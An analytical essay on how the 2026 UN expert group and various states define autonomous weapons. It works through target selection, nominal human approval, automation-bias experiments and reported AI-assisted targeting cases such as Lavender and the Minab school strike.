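Some delegations wanted the definition to depend on a system's purpose. On 31 August, Ireland's delegate opposed adding the words "designed to", calling this another loophole. On the last day, before the group adopted the paragraph, the Chair read several understandings into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair said that "is capable of" governs everything after it, including the manner of engagement. The Chair also said that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function decides whether it meets the definition, and that the group had considered proposals to use such tests but had not adopted them.

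By the chief executive's account, the Altius drone is semi-autonomous under the US directive because its users intend a person to decide on each attack. But under paragraph 25 of the UN text, it counts as autonomous if it can carry out the whole sequence, whatever its users intend.

A rule based on capability is easier to enforce than one based on intentions, because engineers can test what a weapon does when nobody approves a target. Intentions are harder to check, and a government under pressure in a war can change them quickly. Tan argues, however, that the choice to let a weapon act alone is part of what makes it autonomous. This view has some merit, because a capability rule treats an army that always keeps a person in the loop the same as one that never does, and so gives neither a reason to be careful.

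The better view depends on the duty. Testing and legal review happen before use, when reviewers should know the worst a weapon can do. Limits on duration or area apply to a particular operation, where the mode the crew has selected matters more. The UN text uses one definition for both kinds of duty.

It also leaves open what "capable" means for software. Suppose a drone has everything it needs to select targets, but its software waits for a key press, and only an update can remove the wait. If the definition counts abilities that an update could unlock, it may cover a large share of armed drones with a camera and a good processor. If it counts only what the installed version can do, a manufacturer can submit the locked version for review and send out the unlocked one when war begins. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 asked states to review modifications that significantly affect how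 an *existing* autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Under the second reading, a locked drone is not yet an autonomous weapon, so that request wouldn't apply to the update that turned it into one.

### The dispute over "identify"

The Chair's draft of 12 May 2025 dropped "identify" and kept only "select" and "engage". At the September 2025 session, India, Japan and Singapore asked for "identify" to be included, and the Chair issued revised wordings on two successive days. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* also lists a note from the Chair on the critical functions, dated 5 September, the last day of that session. The December draft restored "identify", which then stayed in the text.

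The effect of including "identify" depends on whether identifying a target is separate from selecting it. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and Britain had argued that selection already includes identification. The glossary of the US Department of Defense directive supports their view, because it defines target selection as the identification of a target or specific group of targets for engagement. On that view, a machine that selects targets alone also identifies them alone, so "identify" adds nothing to the criterion.

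The same directive, however, lets a semi-autonomous weapon identify *potential* targets while the operator selects among them. Here identifying means recognising what an object is, and selecting means deciding to attack it. If the UN text uses the words this way, the third verb narrows the definition to systems that can do all three things without human help.

A hypothetical armed drone over a road shows how this could go wrong. Its software detects moving objects, and an operator has two seconds to label each one "military" or "other". The software then decides which of the military objects to attack and when, and fires. The drone counts as autonomous under the May 2025 wording because it selects and engages targets alone. Under the final wording, a government could argue that it doesn't count because a person identified the military objects, even though that person never decided to attack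 any of them.

The phrase "is capable of" closes much of this gap. If the drone's software could have labelled the vehicles without help, the drone is still capable of all three functions, and the operator's clicks don't change its class. At least on the Chair's reading, a drone therefore still meets the definition when an order or a setting adds a token human step. It does not meet the definition if it cannot work without the human step. Designers could exploit this by leaving out the recognition software, but the drone would then be useless whenever the enemy jammed its radio link. Locking the program would be less of a handicap, but the text does not settle whether a drone with a locked program meets the definition.

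Replacing "and" with "or" would block the manoeuvre completely. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard do this in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), where a weapon qualifies if it can "identify, select or attack" a target without another agent's intervention. Under that wording, a missile that recognises ships by itself would qualify even if a captain chose each ship, so the states that worried about guided missiles would have rejected it. The experts could instead have kept "and" but specified that human input counts only if it determines which target the weapon attacks.

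### "Loss of life" and sub-paragraph (b)

The December 2025 draft mentioned lethality only in the name of the weapons. Its sub-paragraph (b) contained a compromise on the word "lethal" that kept a system within the definition even if someone could use it without killing anyone.

At the United Nations meeting on 31 August, South Korea asked to add "with lethal force", or wording about causing death, to the main sentence. It argued that the compromise would survive because (b) would stay the same. Ireland replied that the addition would upset the balance. Panama objected that "lethal" has no legal basis in humanitarian law, which protects civilian objects and protects civilians from injury as well as death. New Zealand said any such addition would need an express understanding that lethality refers to what the system can do, not the result of each use.

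The final text adds "in a way that results in loss of life". Because "is capable of" also applies to this phrase, a system meets this part of the definition if it could kill. A drone that destroys an unattended radar is covered if it could also have killed a radar crew. The Chair's recorded understanding reconciles the phrase, which seems to require a death, with (b), which keeps systems in the definition when nobody dies. This is roughly what New Zealand had asked for.

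On this reading, the new phrase excludes only equipment that cannot kill, such as a signal jammer, and perhaps autonomous weapons that can injure people but not kill them. The US directive is broader because it covers non-lethal as well as lethal force, and it exempts non-lethal weapons only when the targets are objects. An autonomous device for stunning people would therefore need senior approval in the United States even if it could not kill and fell outside paragraph 25.

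Part of the solution exists only in the record of a meeting, so a government that wants a narrow instrument can quote "results in loss of life" and leave out the Chair's explanation. Turkey's delegate stated for the record the same day that Turkey regards paragraph 25 as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings, and sub-paragraph (c) allows every other state to take a similar position.

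### The "human being operating the system"

The last phrase contains the cycle criterion. "Human being" came from the United States, which preferred it to "a human". The UN text covers supervised weapons, as the directive does, because a system can be capable of acting without intervention even if someone could intervene.

The loss of the words "in the execution of these tasks" may matter more. In the December draft, only intervention in identifying, selecting or engaging counted. Suppose a pilot steers a drone to an area by remote control, and the drone then finds and attacks a target by itself. The drone was clearly autonomous under the December wording, because the pilot took no part in those three tasks. The final text no longer ties the intervention to particular tasks, so a state could argue that the drone is not autonomous because a human operated it. The better reading is that the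 drone is still autonomous because it is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without the pilot. That reading again depends on the word "capable", whereas the December draft made the point explicitly.

The new phrase is clearer about commanders. An officer who approves the mission and then leaves is not operating the system, so the approval does not count as a human step. The phrase is harder to apply to networks, because the operator becomes less obvious as the parts of a system become more loosely connected. If an analyst at a distant base confirms each target, for example, it is unclear whether the analyst operates the weapon or only supplies it with information.

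### Narrower definitions from China and Britain

Other governments have set the bar much higher. In a working paper for the UN talks in 2018, China listed five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons:

1. The weapon carries enough force to kill.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out the task.
3. Nobody can terminate the weapon once it has started.
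4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as autonomous, hardly any existing weapon qualifies. A stop button alone rules a system out, so the definition excludes every supervised weapon. The fourth characteristic also makes the definition nearly useless as a basis for new rules, because humanitarian law already forbids weapons that strike regardless of target. In 2022 China itself used the same characteristics to describe only *unacceptable* autonomous weapons, which it distinguished from acceptable ones that people can suspend at any time. The list is coherent as a description of what to ban, but it doesn't help decide which weapons need testing or review. China nevertheless joined the consensus on paragraph 25 and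 welcomed the report at the September preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations transcript.

Britain's 2017 military doctrine counted a system as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which is a test of the machine's intelligence. No weapon of the time could do this, so the government could truthfully state that it had no fully autonomous weapons even though the Royal Navy operated guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition differed from those of most other governments. By 2023 the defence ministry had no operational definition, and a second Lords committee asked it to adopt one.

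Taddeo and Blanchard compared official definitions like these and found that they emphasise different features of the same weapons, which makes it harder for states to agree on rules. They say a definition should address autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and purpose of use. Their own definition makes learning optional, which removes China's fifth requirement. It also separates autonomy from human control, so a weapon can be autonomous with a person in, on or out of the loop. They use purpose only to establish that the system is a weapon, meaning that someone deploys it to exert physical force against an object or a person. This is compatible with the Chair's rejection of purpose, since paragraph 25 presupposes a weapon and its criterion is only what the system can do.

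Definitions differ widely on whether the Israeli Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, counts as autonomous. The drone uses a stored description of enemy radar signals (its target profile) to find radars and destroy them. Tan says it is arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's technical definition.

| Definition | Is the Harpy autonomous? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Yes | It selects a radar after launch, and a type of radar is not a specific target group |
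| Paragraph 25 | Yes | It can identify, select and engage a radar alone, and could kill the crew |
| China (2018) | No | It attacks only radars and does not learn |
| Britain (2017) | No | It matches signals and understands no one's intent |
| Taddeo and Blanchard | Yes, but not as a lethal one | Its purpose is to strike objects, and they reserve "lethal" for weapons aimed at people |

The answer for paragraph 25 also depends on how sub-paragraph (a) treats a crew that chooses the target profile before launch. The rows for the other definitions all use the same facts about the drone. A government that promised to give up autonomous weapons would have to scrap its Harpies under the American definition but could keep buying them under the Chinese one.

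## When a person chooses the targets before activation

The cycle criterion counts only human steps after activation, but people decide a great deal before then. An officer who fires a missile at a particular tank has already chosen the target, and the missile then homes in and explodes without further help. A crew that launches a Harpy drone has chosen only a kind of radar and an area to search, so the drone must find and attack a specific target without further help.

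The criterion can distinguish these two weapons because it applies to one task at a time. Both are autonomous in steering, but the missile is not in choosing a target, because a person chose it before launch. The classification therefore depends on when the choice of target is complete, and armed forces make that choice over many stages.

### How armed forces select a target

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, traces the stages in NATO's planning process. Slightly simplified, they run as follows:

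1. The alliance's governing council decides which sets of targets planners may consider, and the commander issues guidance.
2. Analysts look for objects of interest, locate and describe them, and judge how much each one matters to the enemy.
3. Staff check whether the intelligence is accurate and up to date.
4. Reviewers decide whether the object is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack on it.
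5. Planners rank the remaining targets, weigh the expected harm to civilians and put the approved ones on a list.
6. Just before the attack, the crew confirms that the object in front of them is the one on the list.

A compressed version of the process deals with targets that turn up during an operation.

When people choose an individual target in advance, they can complete nearly all of the targeting work before launch. With an autonomous weapon, they choose a category of target, write a profile that describes it, and decide how closely an object must match. The weapon then searches for a match and makes the final identification. Sari expects autonomous weapons to take over only late tasks like these for the foreseeable future, because a munition has far less processing capacity than a headquarters.

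Neither identifying nor selecting targets is therefore ever fully automatic, even in a weapon that everyone would call autonomous. When a definition refers to a weapon selecting targets by itself, "selecting" must mean only the last part of the process, when the weapon picks an individual object. If it included choosing the category of target, no existing weapon would qualify.

### Five weapons

| Weapon | Who picks the category? | Who picks the individual object? | Autonomous for selecting and engaging? |
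|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-and-forget missile sent at one tank | The operator | The operator | No |
| Harpy | Designers and operators, through a library of radar signals | The drone | Yes |
| SPICE-250 in target recognition mode | Planners, through learned target types | The bomb | Yes |
| Phalanx gun | Designers and crew, through settings for incoming threats | The gun | Yes, with supervision |
| Anti-vehicle mine | Designers, through a trigger or signature | The mine | Yes |

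According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, US policy treats certain fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous because an operator has selected the target.

A crew can launch a Harpy drone without knowing where any enemy radar is. The drone circles, compares the signals it receives with its library of radar signals and dives when one matches. If the radar stops transmitting, the drone breaks off. People have decided that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and have set how close a match must be, but the drone determines which radar it hits.

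The SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, learns before the strike what a type of target looks like, then compares this with images from its camera. Its users also set a policy for secondary targets. The criterion puts it in the same class as the Harpy, although its task is harder because a shape in an image is only a proxy for the facts that make an object a lawful target. The Harpy detects radar transmissions, which are strong evidence of an air-defence radar.

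The Phalanx gun has defended ships since 1980, and more than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted it. It searches, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target without operator input. It mostly fires at missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians. Norway's delegate told the UN expert group that including such guns in the definition would do no harm, because they raise no particular concern about human control. Czechia disagreed and wanted to avoid wording that automatically covered air and missile defences.

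A mine has the simplest mechanism of the five and may remain active the longest. The person who lays it chooses the place, but a vehicle nobody had in mind may set it off years later. The criterion classifies mines correctly, but many governments would rather address them separately from autonomous weapons. The US directive excludes them by name, the CCW has a separate protocol on them, and China's delegate argued for leaving long-established weapons that international law already regulates out of the talks.

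### The two sentences of sub-paragraph 25(a)

Sub-paragraph (a) of paragraph 25 of the UN text covers earlier human choices. Under its first sentence, a weapon stays within the definition even if a person has determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". This covers the Harpy, because its signal library is a set of characteristics. Under the second sentence, a weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets", as with the missile sent at one tank.

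According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the morning meeting on 31 August, China wanted to delete the first sentence because it might bring ordinary missiles into scope. Norway would have preferred to drop the second, arguing that a weapon with a long running time or a wide area of operation raises concerns even if an operator has chosen its target, and that the rules on use should deal with the uncontroversial cases. The Chair treated the two sentences as a package and warned against removing either.

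Israel pointed out that the "set of potential targets" in the first sentence sounds much like a group of targets that a person has selected, which the second sentence excludes. Suppose a planner gives a weapon the positions of twelve identified rocket launchers and lets it strike any three. The first sentence seems to cover the twelve because they are potential targets, but they are also a specific group that a person selected. Israel proposed referring only to the *characteristics* of potential targets, which would have clearly excluded the list of twelve.

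The second sentence also fits awkwardly with the rest of paragraph 25, because it depends on what people do in a particular attack, while the rest depends on what a weapon can do. A SPICE-250 is within the definition when it recognises targets by itself, but the second sentence seems to exclude the same bomb when the crew assigns it one particular launcher. The United States had raised this issue in its statement on *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), using the example of a missile that can select and engage tanks. It suggested considering whether the concern is about a type of weapon or about how people use it.

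The exclusion works well for limits on a particular operation but poorly for testing and legal review. Sub-paragraph (a) doesn't distinguish between these duties, so a government could avoid a review by citing the second sentence and promising that crews will always choose the target.

### "Specific group of targets"

In August 2026 the Chair proposed adding the word "specific" before "group of targets", to make clear that a vague group would not be enough. Most delegations accepted the aim, but many wanted the word in a different place.

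The ICRC proposed "group of specific targets" because it feared that "group of targets" could be read as a class, such as tanks in general. A commander could then order a weapon to attack tanks, claim to have determined the group, and so exclude the weapon from the definition, even though the weapon selected each tank. Brazil, Switzerland, Norway, Austria, Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh were among those who preferred the ICRC's word order.

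Pakistan explained the risk most fully. It argued that armed forces usually define a group by its characteristics, so if such a group counted as specific, the second sentence would undo the first. The definition would then exclude a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area, which Pakistan called "the paradigm case". Pakistan wanted to drop the reference to a group and write "specific target or targets", and Mexico proposed the same that afternoon.

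The Chair kept the original order. If every member of the group had to be an individual target, "specific target or targets" would already cover them and the word "group" would add nothing. This means the two versions differ in substance. The Chair's version allows a person to choose a formation without choosing each vehicle in it.

The difference between "group of specific targets" and "specific group of targets" matters for some real weapons. CNAS (2021) describes two-stage munitions, in which a guided carrier flies to a concentration of targets that people have selected and releases smaller guided munitions. Each of these selects and attacks one target in the group by itself. The first wording would arguably require a planner to have picked out every vehicle beforehand, while the second requires only picking out the formation.

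Hours before the group adopted its report on 4 September, the Chair read an agreed interpretation into the record. According to the United Nations transcript, a specific group is one that the people responsible for the attack have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If the system decides what to attack within a category, the first sentence applies and the weapon stays within the definition. This interpretation gave the ICRC most of the meaning it wanted, but the text did not use the ICRC's wording.

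The interpretation settles the case of "all tanks" but leaves a smaller gap. Suppose a tank formation is moving along a road that farmers also use. Planners have identified the formation, so the two-stage munition is outside the definition. Yet each small munition still has to distinguish a tank from a tractor with no person checking the result, as a SPICE-250 does in target recognition mode. The difference is that the planners knew there were tanks at that spot, though this knowledge becomes less reliable the longer the munition takes to arrive.

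### When a choice goes stale

Brazil objected to the second sentence because it sets no limit on how long ago the person chose the target. It accepted that the sentence should exclude ordinary fire-and-forget weapons, which operate for a short time. But a loitering munition might circle for hours or even days in search of a chosen target, and the circumstances could change completely in that time. Ireland's delegate agreed, calling the sentence a loophole because an operator's assessment degrades the longer a system operates "in space and time" (United Nations, 2026, transcript of the afternoon meeting).

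This can happen quickly. Suppose an operator selects a vehicle that can drive at 40 kilometres per hour, or about 11 metres per second.

- If the weapon arrives after 30 seconds, the vehicle is at most 333 metres from where the operator saw it, within a circle of about 0.35 square kilometres.
- If the weapon arrives after two hours, the vehicle may be 80 kilometres away, within a circle of about 20,000 square kilometres.

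The second weapon takes 240 times as long, but it may have to search an area 57,600 times as large, because the area grows with the square of time. Roads and terrain would reduce both figures. The vehicle's legal status can also change, for instance if its crew surrenders, and the weapon may be unable to detect this even if the vehicle never moves.

Brazil proposed that the exclusion should apply only if people also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Switzerland supported this, and Germany, Norway and Peru showed interest. In the afternoon the Chair tried a shorter version, "and the moment of engagement". Britain objected that nobody determines the exact moment at which a mine, a loitering munition or even a precision-guided missile strikes. Singapore gave torpedoes as another example, since their targets move after launch. Turkey objected that a weapon would have to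 pass two tests instead of one to stay outside the definition, so more weapons would fall within it. Pakistan welcomed the addition for the same reason.

Brazil, like Britain, preferred "circumstances" to "moment". India asked what determining the circumstances would mean, and South Korea doubted that anyone could determine them precisely on a battlefield. The United States suggested "the timing of the attack". The Chair ended the day by naming the British and American versions as the two remaining options.

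The transcripts do not record which of the two, if either, was adopted. Brazil's condition probably failed, at least in its full form. When the Chair explained the second sentence on 4 September, the Chair addressed only who must determine the group of targets and did not mention time or circumstances. The explanation also closely matched the assurance that Pakistan had requested if the text kept the word "group". Pakistan had offered to drop its other demands on that wording in return for a confirmed time condition, so it would have needed the assurance less if it had won that condition.

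Singapore and India argued that a time condition was unnecessary because another paragraph of the draft already dealt with limits on duration and area. This argument is circular because those limits apply to lethal autonomous weapons, so a munition that the second sentence excludes from the definition would not have to observe them. France made a better argument that the law of armed conflict still governs any weapon outside the definition. But that law sets no maximum search time, and Brazil wanted the additional rules specifically for weapons that search for a long time.

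A time limit would also be easier to apply than a reference to circumstances. South Korea suggested a general time frame, which a lawyer could check against a mission plan. Bangladesh warned that a broad time window might meet this requirement while the system still decided when to strike within it. A useful rule would therefore need to set a maximum length for the window, probably a different one for moving and fixed targets.

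### Weapons that have to find the chosen target

A weapon that arrives late may have to look for its target again, which makes it harder to tell whether a person or the weapon chose the target. The US directive counts some missiles as semi-autonomous even if they lock on to a target only after launch. The crew must use tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected target is in the seeker's field of view when the seeker switches on.

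The physicist Mark Gubrud criticised this rule in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2015. A missile that locks on after launch has to search an area, compare what it finds with a stored description and select one object. Gubrud argued that such a missile finds its own target, whatever the operator intended, and that the "semi-autonomous" class therefore lets through weapons that the policy is meant to control. One example was the American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which has to pick out its target ship with its own sensors.

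The Pentagon's rule has some logic. Selecting means choosing among alternatives, as Sari points out, so a missile that finds only one ship has nothing to select. If it finds three, it must select one. Whether the same missile with the same orders makes a selection therefore depends on how many ships are there when it arrives. The crew can predict this fairly well for a two-minute flight but rather badly for an hour-long one.

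Gubrud's criticism is right about such longer flights, because the operator's intention doesn't help a missile distinguish a destroyer from a ferry. It would be better to classify these weapons by whether they can select the wrong object when several are present, which engineers can test, than by whether the crew expects only one.

### Who verifies the individual target?

The distinction between choosing a category and choosing an object also matters in existing law. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four parts in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026):

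1. Gather information about the possible target.
2. Assess how reliable the information is.
3. Decide whether the object is a military objective in law.
4. Confirm that this particular object is the one the weapon will hit, which Sari calls individuation.

A lawyer can establish months ahead that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives, but this doesn't show that the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher. In Sari's example, it might be an ice-cream van. Military manuals support the view that the duty concerns individual targets. Norway's, for instance, requires those carrying out a planned attack to locate "the right person".

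If a person chooses the individual target, people can complete all four parts of the duty before launch. If the weapon chooses, there is no individual object to confirm yet. People can still do the legal work for the whole category, build the target profile and set the required confidence, but the weapon then has to gather the information, assess the match and confirm the object. Sari concludes that in this case nobody can complete the duty at activation and that the machine must perform the last part.

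The ICRC (2026), by contrast, holds that people must determine whether their attacks are lawful and that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes". As Sari describes the ICRC's position, the attack begins at activation, and the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might carry out during the period and within the area of operation will be lawful. The ICRC proposes limits on targets, duration, area and situations of use to make this judgement realistic.

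Sari has three objections. First, the ICRC lets machines perform technical tasks but reserves legal ones for people, and matching an object to a profile is part of the legal duty to verify targets. Second, there is no particular object to classify at activation. Third, the ICRC insists that an attacker keep gathering and evaluating information during an attack as far as feasible. If the attack starts at activation and no person takes part afterwards, only the machine can do this. Sari argues that the ICRC's position, taken to its conclusion, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, although the ICRC wants to ban only some of them.

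A Harpy drone might be sent to search a stretch of desert for half an hour. Planners know that only enemy air-defence radars transmit a certain signal there. Before launch, a person can judge that anything transmitting that signal in the area is a military objective, and this judgement covers every radar the drone might find. This largely answers the second objection, because although the drone still performs the match, a person has already decided that a match in that area during that half hour is enough to justify an attack.

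Suppose that an enemy crew parks its radar beside a school after the launch. The signal still matches. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and nobody could have made that comparison without knowing about the school. Sari lists three possible solutions. The weapon could hand the decision back to a person, but that slows the attack. It could make the assessment itself, but experts widely agree that this is beyond current systems. Or it could break off whenever civilians or civilian objects are at risk, but a drone that only compares radar signals can't detect the school. In practice, both Sari's reasoning and the ICRC's would limit the Harpy to short searches in places where planners can rule out such surprises.

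The two views differ once a weapon has better sensors. If the drone also had a camera that reliably detected people and buildings and made it turn away from them, Sari would count this as part of how the attacker obeys the law. The ICRC would still require the commander to be satisfied before launch about every possible strike, so a commander who knew little about the area couldn't rely on the camera instead.

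Sari describes more accurately what happens after launch, because the software has to distinguish the launcher from the van when no person is there to do it. But the ICRC's rule about who bears the risk of ignorance is safer. Without it, a commander could launch into an unfamiliar town and blame the recognition software for the result. Sari comes close to this rule by requiring that an operator who delegates a task be able to anticipate how the system will perform it and account for the result afterwards. A commander who knows nothing about the town can hardly meet that condition.

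### Planning as a form of control

The Netherlands has argued that good planning can provide enough human control by itself. *Regulating autonomous weapons* (The Strategist, 2017) describes the Dutch view that people can exercise meaningful control in a "wider loop" that includes deciding what the weapon may attack. If people keep control of the targeting criteria and the weapon is well designed and tested, they can trust it on many missions to select and engage targets without anyone watching.

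The article illustrates this with three functions: defining a class of targets, selecting a target and engaging it. A Patriot battery that waits for an operator to press "Confirm" only selects the target, so it is one-third autonomous. The Phalanx and the anti-tank mine both select and engage targets, so they are two-thirds autonomous. Only a machine that also defined the class of targets would be fully autonomous, and the article's only example is Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films.

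A practical argument for accepting human control at the planning stage is that requiring a person to approve each attack would outlaw the Phalanx and most sea mines, which their owners won't give up. People can also think more carefully during planning than when approving an attack at the last second.

However, every weapon in the table above, including the mine, has a person in its wider loop, so a definition based on that loop would exempt them all from oversight. Cuba's delegate also told the expert group, in the same objection Brazil raised, that choosing a target during planning doesn't guarantee control over a weapon in a changing environment.

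The Dutch view works better as a way to show that people control a weapon than as a reason to exempt the weapon from that requirement. Under the first sentence of sub-paragraph (a), a weapon still meets the definition when people plan its target category in advance, but a state can cite careful planning as evidence of human control. The strength of that evidence depends on where the weapon operates and for how long. A Harpy that searches a known air-defence site for twenty minutes and a mine that lies under a road for ten years both have a person in the wider loop, but only the Harpy's planners could have had a reasonable idea of what their weapon would hit.

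## When a person approves but does not decide

A weapon that waits for a click is semi-autonomous in Scharre's classes and under the US directive, even if nobody thinks before clicking. Nominal approval is a sign-off by a person who lacks the time, information, authority or willingness to refuse. Any one of these can be missing while the others are present:

- Time: an operator needs a minute to compare a target with the map but has ten seconds.
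- Information: the operator sees a marker and a confidence score, but not the intelligence behind them.
- Authority: an analyst may comment on a target, but only a senior officer can remove it from the list.
- Willingness: the operator could refuse but never does, perhaps because the software is usually right or because only a refusal needs a written explanation.

An inspector can check the first three by looking at the screen, the staffing plan and the orders, but can judge willingness only from what people do when a recommendation is wrong.

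Six months after the first US directive came out, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, asked whether an operator has to move a cursor over a target to "select" it, or can just say "Go" when the software offers only one. DiNapoli raises the same problem with the phrase "human in the loop", which sets no minimum quality for the human's part and so encourages policymakers to add a person and do nothing more.

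Paragraph 25 of the UN text partly solves this problem for a drone that needs only a token key press from its operator, because the drone is still "capable of" acting alone. It doesn't help with decision-support software, which recommends targets to a person who formally decides. The software doesn't fire weapons, and the person who approves each target has, at least on paper, determined the target.

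### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for it in 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's military aircraft from the enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

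Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 19% among people least familiar with AI, 29% in the middle of the range and 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. However, changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong. Participants had got 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice from any source.

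A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in an estimated 8.3% of cases and the public in 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, which is a sensible reason to trust it more. Training may explain the difference between the groups, although the study can't prove this.

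Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people distrust good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. This comparison looks doubtful because the paper seems to include rounds in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44% of rounds, there should be about 519 trials, including those rounds, and the paper counts 516. A participant who keeps a right answer after the AI gives the same answer has not rejected its advice. The figures for wrong advice, 8% and 18%, also seem to include people whose first answer was already wrong. Among those who started with the right answer, the share who gave it up was probably higher.

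People do sometimes reject a machine's correct output. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, believed otherwise.

Approving targets in a war is probably harder than the experiment in several respects. The participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an approver usually sees the recommendation first and has no judgement of their own to compare it with. The advice in the experiment was also wrong about half the time. A review of earlier research quoted by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. An approver whose software has been right 200 times in a row is therefore less well placed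 to notice an error in the 201st case than a cadet who has just seen the advice fail.

### The Patriot incidents

Automation bias can be an organisational habit, as it was when Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. According to Horowitz and Kahn, three people died after failures in the automated tracking and in the system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy missiles. The crews could have overruled the machine, but established practice was to default to the automated settings. An operator who accepts a false classification under such a practice is doing what the unit expects, so it is hard to blame the operator's psychology alone. Retraining individual operators wouldn't fix the problem unless the practice changed too.

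### Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, which relies on unnamed intelligence sources, reported that the system marked up to 37,000 people and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. Officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists and did not have to check why it had marked someone. One source, whom Longreads (2024) quotes from the investigation, spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* adds, from the same investigation, that the army knew the system made errors in about 10% of cases.

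If these figures are right, one person could have approved the whole list of 37,000 targets in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. About 3,700 of the targets would have been errors, and checking each target's sex would have caught very few of them.

The army disputes this account. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the army rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. In a reply quoted by The Conversation, the army said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law. The reply describes what analysts have to do, but not how long they took or how often they refused. The same article cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence officer called human review of every AI-generated target in Gaza "not feasible at all".

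Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports of decisions within seconds are probably wrong. They argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence in a target the commanders had decided to require. The approval times are therefore not established, but if the commanders' threshold explains who ended up on the list, setting it was the important human decision, and a later sign-off on each name may still have added little.

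### AI-supported targeting in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that the US military has confirmed using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. The main one is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite, drone and other intelligence to identify possible targets. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes, according to a Reuters report cited in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to pick out points of interest but does not directly create targets, as The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* explains.

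On the first day, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab, next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian harm in war, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so what follows comes from officials who talked to reporters:

- The targeting data was seven years old and did not show the school. At least one analyst had raised the problem with a colleague years earlier, but officials kept revalidating the site as a lawful target (Reader Supported News' *Four Months After the Horrific Iran School Bombing*).
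- The targeting platform displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials ignored them for "expediency", as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relates.
- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)).
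- Investigators blamed old imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, according to a summary of Bloomberg's findings by Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*.

If these accounts are accurate, Minab is a clear case of nominal approval but weaker evidence against AI. An old list and a hurried staff could have produced the same strike without any machine learning, and the software apparently warned its users. The approvals failed because each one relied on the one before, and repeatedly revalidating a site adds no safety if nobody looks at a new picture of it.

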